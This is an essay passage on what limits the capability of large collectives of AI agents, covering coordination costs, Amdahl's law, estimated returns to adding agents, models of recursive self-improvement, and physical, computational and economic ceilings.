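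Some ways of organising a group put a ceiling on its output, because coordination takes time. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and has to spend one hour a week with each colleague. A group of *n* people has *n(41 − n)* hours left for its work. This peaks at 420 hours with 20 or 21 people, and a group of 41 has no time left. If each person instead needs to talk to only five others, 35 hours a week remain for work, and output can rise with every new member. The ceiling in this example comes from requiring everyone to talk to everyone, and large organisations have departments and managers to avoid this.

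Reorganising can't help with steps that have to happen one after another. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl described this limit for computers with many processors. If a share *s* of a job is serial, meaning that nobody can divide it, the speed-up from *n* workers is

*speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)*

The speed-up never exceeds 1/*s*, however large *n* becomes. mempko's *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* gives the example of a job that is 5% serial, which can go at most 20 times as fast. Ten workers make it 6.9 times as fast, 100 workers 16.8 times, and 1,000 workers 19.6 times.

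Amdahl's law limits how fast a group can finish a given job. The group can still get more done in total, because workers can take on other jobs while they wait for the serial part to finish. The limit on speed also rises if someone finds a way to shorten the serial part.

Under this law, measurements of *λ* in small teams can also mislead. With eight workers, the 5% serial job behaves as if *λ* were about 0.7, and with 19 workers as if it were 0.5. A researcher who tested only teams of this size might conclude that a million workers would be thousands of times as fast as one, when they could never be more than 20 times as fast.

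### Estimates for teams of AI agents

Understanding AI reports Ord's estimate that *λ* is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, about the same as economists find for human teams. In that range, 100 agents would finish a job 10 to 25 times as fast as one agent but use four to ten times as many agent-hours.

For the Navier–Stokes result, the same range implies that one agent would have needed about a year if *λ* was 0.5, or about six years if it was 0.7, to match what 10,000 agents did in 88 hours. Perfect division of the work would imply a century. These estimates assume that one agent could have solved the problem at all and that an estimate of *λ* for a different model holds for a much larger team. Nobody has tested either assumption.

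Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, thinks the returns are much worse than this for harder problems. He distinguishes several kinds of diminishing returns. Under a power law, doubling the output takes four times the input if the exponent is 0.5 and 1,024 times the input if it is 0.1. Under logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in the number of agents adds the same amount of output, and under sub-logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Naam concludes that the best available experiments with larger teams show logarithmic or sub-logarithmic gains, although he would like more data.

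The differences between the rules are modest for small teams and enormous for large ones. The table shows a team's speed under each rule as a multiple of a single agent's speed. The logarithmic figures rest on the assumption that each doubling of the team adds the speed of one agent working alone.

| Rule | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | 1 billion agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, *λ* = 0.7 | 25 | 631 | 2.0 million |
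| Power law, *λ* = 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 32,000 |
| Logarithmic | 7.6 | 14.3 | 30.9 |
| Amdahl's law, 5% serial | 16.8 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Only the last rule has a ceiling. With logarithmic returns, output keeps growing as agents are added, but so slowly that a team of a billion does the work of 31 agents, which amounts to a ceiling for most practical purposes.

Naam points out that forecasts of very rapid AI progress assume much better returns to research labour than Ord estimates. In one model he cites, by Alan Chan and colleagues, software improves about 2.6 times as fast when research labour doubles. This implies a *λ* of about 1.4, meaning that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. With *λ* in Ord's range, doubling the labour would make progress only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. If Ord's estimate is even roughly right for AI research, the forecasts' assumption is far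 too optimistic.

But Ord and Naam are partly measuring different things. *λ* describes how much sooner a group finishes work, and Naam agrees that more agents can solve many problems faster. His pessimism is about scores on problems that one agent finds difficult. A test score can't exceed 100%, so it must level off even if the team's real ability keeps growing. Higher scores are also a poor measure of how much useful research a team gets done each month. However, a *λ* measured on work that one agent can finish may not hold for discoveries that no agent can make alone, and Naam expects runaway self-improvement to require such discoveries.

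His most practical figure comes from OpenAI, where tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If the relationship between them were a power law, its exponent would be about 0.1. However, a shortage of chips may have limited the experiments, and agents can use tokens for many things besides starting experiments. The figure therefore shows how little extra computing can achieve when something else is scarce, but it can't be used to estimate *λ*.

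### Whether agents can avoid these costs

AI agents avoid some of the problems that Brooks described. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that new copies can start with the same training and information as the rest of the team. They can also share code and records of experiments without years of education. He expects this to cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together.

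Sharing everything still requires a lot of reading. If each of 10,000 agents writes one report and reads everyone else's, the team has to process almost 100 million copies. Agents can read summaries instead, but then some of them will miss something they needed. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* says that agents perform better when they share important context, but that they also need to coordinate to avoid interfering with each other's work. Training them for teamwork could raise *λ*, although Noam Brown of OpenAI called multi-agent behaviour very difficult to train.

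Copies that start with the same information tend to have the same ideas, and their correlated errors limit how much adding more copies helps. Trammell accepts that this is a severe limitation today. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because artificial neural networks are much easier to change than brains.

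Developers can probably make copies reason differently to some extent, for example by training them on different material. But the copies would then lose some of their ability to understand each other's work without explanation. They could still share a common store of results. Nobody has yet shown how much diversity a large team can gain before poorer coordination outweighs the benefit.

Another reply is that a faster team of agents can use its speed to make the next AI model more intelligent, even though the team itself does not become more intelligent. According to Understanding AI, Brown doubts that running more agents in parallel will make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, but does not rule out a threefold increase. If *λ* is between 0.5 and 0.7, tripling the pace takes five to nine times as many agents, while a hundredfold increase takes 720 to 10,000 times as many.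 AI research might need fewer agents than this, because it consists largely of long tasks with measurable progress, on which agent teams have done best.

### Self-improvement and the technology for dividing work

When AI does AI research, better results can increase the number of researchers. Suppose *A* now stands for how efficiently an AI uses computing power, and *C* for the amount of computing power available. The AI workforce is then *L = CA*. Substituting this into the idea production function gives

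*growth in A = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)*

With constant computing power, the percentage growth rate of *A* rises over time if *λ* is greater than *β*. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If *λ* is smaller, the growth rate falls, but *A* still has no ceiling. A *λ* of 0.5 therefore still allows an explosion if ideas get harder to find slowly enough, but it would be a serious obstacle if *β* for AI research were anywhere near the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues found for the whole economy.

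Estimates of this loop's strength differ. In an earlier article, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a less discouraging result with what it calls a very rough calibration. In its model, Anthropic would have met the condition for a self-sustaining loop if moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised research productivity by 15%. A 15% rise in overall research productivity would require a larger rise in the tasks that AI speeds up, because research needs more than labour.

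Trammell argues that both kinds of estimate leave something out, because the usual formula allows any amount of progress in any amount of time, given enough researchers. His example is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the factory would let them test many changes at once, but somebody would have to build it first.

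He calls such tools parallelization technology, and includes the software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In his model, the useful amount of research effort is the smaller of two quantities, the effort available and the effort that this technology can put to use. At any moment, then, there is a ceiling on how fast research can go. Whether the ceiling keeps rising determines what happens once AI has automated research:

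1. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, it makes no difference, and the usual models are right.
2. If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
3. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

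Knowledge keeps growing in all of these cases, and even in the third it grows exponentially. Trammell thinks that automating research will probably produce an explosion. His model does, however, make forecasts of when it would happen less reliable, because historical data can't show how quickly the ceiling rises. He thinks the ceiling seldom mattered in the past, because researchers were usually scarcer than ways to divide their work.

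In experiments by Wang and colleagues, ten teams of ten agents beat one team of 100, a small example of such a ceiling. Dividing the agents into smaller teams raised the number that could usefully work on the problem. Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling directly by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, then repeating the test with better coordination software. The agents could, for example, try to make the training of a small language model more efficient.

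More computing power can't replace all the steps that have to happen in order. Researchers can't skip them by trying every possible AI model at once and keeping the best, because there are far too many models to store, let alone test. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters were only a 0 or a 1, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models.

Ord argues that growth also depends on the length of each round of improvement, which he calls the generation time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers, and therefore their own speed, in two years. The next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This works only if rounds can become arbitrarily short. If designing, building and testing a new system always takes at least a day, only finitely many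 rounds fit into any finite period, so growth cannot become infinite in that time. It could still be faster than exponential for a while. Ord expects real growth to follow an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens, as do Genewein and colleagues, but none of them can say at what level it will flatten. It might be just above human ability or many orders of magnitude higher.

### Slow and fast corporations

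In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate the effect of automation by imagining its opposite. They describe three AI companies that each have the same total computing power.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
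| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | A normal mixture | All equal to the best |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little in its week, and Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of NormalCorp's time or less. If so, the argument goes, a similar step up from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and his best guess is about twentyfold. Anyone who expects automation to make little difference would need to explain why losing labour would slow progress so much more than gaining it would speed progress up.

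The calculation accounts for crowding by assuming an exponent of 0.7 for the step from 800 to 4,000 employees but only 0.3 for the step from 4,000 to 200,000. Each step then multiplies the useful workforce by about three, even though the second makes the staff fifty times larger. Most of AutomatedCorp's twentyfold speed-up therefore has to come from faster and better researchers, which makes the thought experiment a stronger argument for fast minds than for many minds. It also assumes that somebody has already solved the problem of copies that think alike.

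The main weakness of the slow-corporations thought experiment is that its companies differ in labour but not in computing power. Greenblatt and Lifland consider the analogy of a farm, where losing nearly all the water would ruin the harvest but having a hundred times as much would hardly improve it. They answer that AI research kept progressing while its computing power grew more than ten-million-fold, so it doesn't seem to depend on one narrow balance between labour and computing power. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025), replies that the scarce resource may be experiments close to the size of the largest current models. The number of such experiments did not grow in the same way, because the largest models grew too.

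Dividing the chips among the researchers strengthens the commenter's point. In the thought experiment, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp each have about 10 million of Nvidia's H100 chips for a calendar year. NormalCorp therefore has 2,500 chip-years for each year of a researcher's work, while AutomatedCorp has one and must use part of it to run the researcher. Greenblatt and Lifland expect that, by then, better algorithms will let many experiments use much less compute. Even so, AutomatedCorp's researchers would have to learn far more from each experiment than people do now, or spend much of their fifty years waiting for results.

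## Limits set by physics and computation

Better coordination software would let more agents work usefully at once, and more chips would let them run more experiments. But some limits would remain however well people organised a collective. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds:

- **Physics.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computing and storage need energy and space.
- **Real time.** Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately take as long as they take.
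- **Physical manipulation.** Building things takes time and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible.
- **Ignorance.** Measurements are never perfectly precise, which limits prediction and control.
- **Complexity.** Some problems may need too many steps for any computer.
- **Logic.** Some questions have no general method of solution.

They add that the list doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could do particular things, such as "curing" ageing. That depends on how far away each limit is.

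### Distance and delay

Light needs about 67 milliseconds to travel 20,000 km, the distance along the Earth's surface to its far side. In that time a 3 GHz processor completes 200 million cycles. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures this kind of delay as

*S = length / (signal speed × time per step)*

which is the number of steps each part of a system completes while a signal crosses it. For a human brain *S* is about 1, because signals cross 10 cm at about 100 metres a second and a nerve cell's cycle takes about a millisecond. For a worldwide network of 3 GHz processors it is 200 million.

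A mind can't act as a whole faster than signals can cross it. Human minds act as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, so Sandberg calculates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be up to 30,000 km across before delays slowed it down. The limit shrinks as the mind speeds up, to 600 km at 50 times human speed (the speed of the researchers at AutomatedCorp) and 30 metres at a million times (the speed of Vinge's prisoner).

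A larger mind must therefore either think more slowly as a whole or let its parts act alone. Parts of the human brain already act alone to some extent. Low-level systems handle most perception and quick reactions, and slower, higher-level systems step in when necessary. Sandberg conjectures that much larger minds could work the same way with more levels. The top level would be slow, but the lower levels would do most of the work without waiting for it.

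Communication delays make a large, fast collective less like a single mind, but they needn't make it less capable. To a mind a million times as fast as a human one, a message from the other side of the world would seem to take 19 hours. Scientists once collaborated despite longer delays, using letters that took weeks to arrive.

Sandberg also worked out designs for giant computers. One, called Zeus, is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 km and nearly twice the mass of the Earth. Its processors form a surface layer only 1,350 metres thick, and the connections between them take up about 2,200 times as much space. Another, Uranos, is a swarm of machines around a star like the Sun. It has far more energy and more room to shed heat, so it could erase about 30 trillion times as many bits a second as Zeus. But a message between distant parts of Uranos would take 11 minutes on average,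 while light crosses the radius of Zeus in 0.03 seconds. A designer has to accept slower communication to get more energy and better cooling.

### Energy, speed and memory

Three results limit what a computer of any design can do with a given amount of energy and matter.

Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing a bit at *kT* ln 2, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Erasure turns two possible states into one, and the lost information has to leave the computer as heat.

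The second result limits speed. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd derived that a computer with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/(*πħ*) operations a second, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. The limit follows from a theorem of quantum mechanics about how quickly a system can change from one distinguishable state to another.

Under Bekenstein's bound, a region of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can store at most 2*πRE*/(*ħc* ln 2) bits of memory, because it has only finitely many distinguishable states. Here *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light.

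The table compares these limits with present hardware. The energy and speed figures are for Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second on 700 watts. They rest on the rough assumption that each operation takes a thousand elementary steps, each erasing one bit.

| Quantity | Physical limit | Present hardware | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy to erase a bit at room temperature | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules | 240,000-fold |
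| Operations per second in 1 kg | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 10¹⁸ | 10³²-fold |
| Bits stored in 1 kg and 1 litre | 1.6 × 10⁴² | 10¹⁵ (a large solid-state drive) | 10²⁷-fold |

Exponential growth can quickly close even enormous gaps between current computers and physical limits. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year. If energy efficiency improved at that rate, chips would reach Landauer's minimum in about 30 years. At the same rate, computing speed would reach Lloyd's bound in about 185 years.

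Landauer's minimum is the nearest of the three limits, but engineers might partly avoid it. As Lloyd explains, Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation without erasing anything, so calculation itself requires no minimum amount of energy. However, correcting errors requires erasure, and every real computer makes errors.

Lloyd's bound is almost certainly out of reach. A computer would have to convert all its mass into energy to achieve it, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even with only one error in ten billion operations, the computer would have to shed about 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat, roughly the Sun's output, from a volume of one litre. Lloyd estimates a limit of about 10⁴⁰ operations a second for ordinary matter. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that the bound for the extreme case is also too high, by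 a factor of a thousand for parallel computation and a billion for serial computation.

Current storage is also far from Bekenstein's bound. Lloyd sees no physical reason to rule out storing one bit on each atom, which would give about 10²⁵ bits per kilogram. That is far below the bound but ten billion times as much as the drive in the table.

Lloyd's bound also doesn't depend on how a computer is organised. Dividing the energy among a million processors makes each of them a million times slower, so the total number of operations stays the same. At the physical limit, a collective would have no more raw computing power than a single machine with the same energy.

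### Problems that more minds can't solve

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, somebody could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. The theorem also applies to a network of computers, because one program can simulate the whole network.

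Other problems are solvable in principle but may take too long. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Anyone can check a proposed group quickly, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying every group, and three billion users can form more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ groups of that size. The P versus NP question, which is still open, is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

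If a problem of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling the number of agents increases the largest solvable *n* by only one. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through *n* cities, the best known method that works in every case takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. Going from one agent to 10,000 would add 13 cities, and going to a billion would add 30. A one-kilogram computer running at Lloyd's bound for a year couldn't solve the problem for 200 cities with this method.

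Yet researchers have found the shortest route through 24,978 places in Sweden, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units. By June other researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528, so his was within 0.01% of the best possible. In May 2004 they proved it was the best, after the equivalent of 85 years of computing on one processor. The 2ⁿ figure is for a method guaranteed to work on the hardest cases, and real maps are often much easier. The 2003 route was also good enough for a traveller to use before anyone had proved it was the shortest, so intractability limits guarantees of a perfect answer much more than it limits useful answers.

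Some supposed limits have also turned out not to exist. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of simple conditions. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that an OpenAI proof refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a faster method. That method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, and Impagliazzo told the news agency AFP that almost nobody would notice any immediate consequences (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). But a better idea removed this limit, and a larger collective may be more likely to have such ideas.

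AI has also proved that other limits are real. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI that the permanent of a square table of numbers has no efficient formula built from additions and multiplications. The number of operations must eventually grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

Quantum computers won't remove all such limits either. In November 2026 an AI system at the company Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026), an exponential speedup is possible only if the problem has mathematical structure that a quantum method can use, at least if speed is measured by how many times the computer has to read its input.

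### A theoretical maximum of intelligence

Computer scientists also have a theoretical upper bound on intelligence itself. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power. It works roughly like this:

1. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, and gives shorter programs more weight.
2. After each observation, it gives more weight to the programs that predicted it and less to the others.
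3. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward in the long run, averaged over all these possible environments.

After seeing the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, for example, AIXI would assign a high probability to 10, because "add two" is a short rule. It would still give a little weight to longer rules that predict other numbers. It also explores without a separate instruction, because information that improves later decisions has value in step 3.

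No agent can score higher than AIXI on the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which Genewein and colleagues use. This limit also applies to a collective whose members act together as one agent. But the score is an average over all computable tasks, so a specialised system can beat AIXI on a particular task. AIXI also has to learn from experience, and it can't predict the toss of a fair coin better than chance.

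Nobody can build AIXI, because weighing every possible program would require infinite computation. Programs that approximate it can improve with more computing power, but the simplest ones need very rapidly growing amounts to make steady gains. Nobody can calculate how close humanity is to the maximum either, because the score is incomputable. AIXI shows that intelligence has a ceiling by this measure, but it gives no reason to expect progress to stop near the human level.

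### Ten thousand years of growth

The economy seems to have a ceiling too. Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, argued that present growth rates can't last another ten thousand years. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes the calculation:

1. If the world economy doubles every 15 years, it doubles about 667 times in ten thousand years, which multiplies it by 10²⁰⁰.
2. Even at the speed of light, people couldn't reach anything more than ten thousand light years away. The whole galaxy contains only about 10⁷⁰ atoms.
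3. Each atom would therefore have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living.

Even slow economic growth would eventually reach physical limits. Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that at 2% growth a year, the economy would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years, or several of today's world economies for every atom in our galaxy. If AI made the economy double every year, it would reach that size within about 250 years.

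An obvious reply is that value need not grow with the amount of matter. A better song uses no more atoms than a worse one, and Newton's laws take up less space than the tables of planetary positions they can replace. Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom*, answers with a deliberately extravagant case. Suppose that the best second of someone's life were worth as much as the whole world's annual output, and that every atom in the galaxy were a person who enjoyed a full year of such seconds. At 2% a year, the economy would reach even that value in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky overestimates the number of seconds in a year tenfold, but correcting this changes the answer by only about a century.)

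He grants that this isn't a proof. A commenter on the EA Forum version of *This Can't Go On* points out that several economies per atom may seem absurd without being physically impossible. Atoms may also be the wrong unit. Unenumerated's *Staving off cosmic Malthus* (2009) suggests there may be more "room at the bottom" than a count of atoms implies. Even if each atom could support a trillion times as much value as expected, though, 2% annual growth would use up the extra room in 1,400 years.

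The argument is therefore strong against constant percentage growth, but it doesn't imply that growth must stop after ten thousand years. If a civilisation expanded at a constant speed, the volume it reached could grow with the cube of time. Its resources could keep growing for a very long time, although the percentage growth rate would fall towards zero.

If memory is finite, knowledge also has a limit. A library of fixed size can have only finitely many different contents, so at least one version cannot be improved on. But a memory of only 250 bits has more possible states than the galaxy has atoms, so this limit does not help predict when useful discoveries would run out.

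### Which limits would matter in practice

Limits on energy and computing power matter only in principle to whether a collective can become superintelligent. The world uses electricity at an average rate of about 3.5 trillion watts. If each arithmetic operation erased a thousand bits at Landauer's minimum energy, that would power about 10³⁰ operations a second. By a common but very uncertain estimate, 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match a human brain. On these assumptions, today's electricity supply could power the equivalent of more than 100,000 brains for every living person. Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence requires a system to outperform only tens of thousands of experts.

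Computing power doesn't guarantee intelligence, and diminishing returns to research could halt progress long before physical limits do. But nothing about those physical limits suggests a ceiling near the ability of present-day civilisation.

Limits on prediction and on the speed of experiments would constrain a superintelligent collective much sooner than the physical limits on computation. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 40 days. A trial that follows patients for ten years takes ten years, even if a billion agents analyse the results. Accurate simulations could replace some trials, but researchers would first have to check the simulations against real patients.
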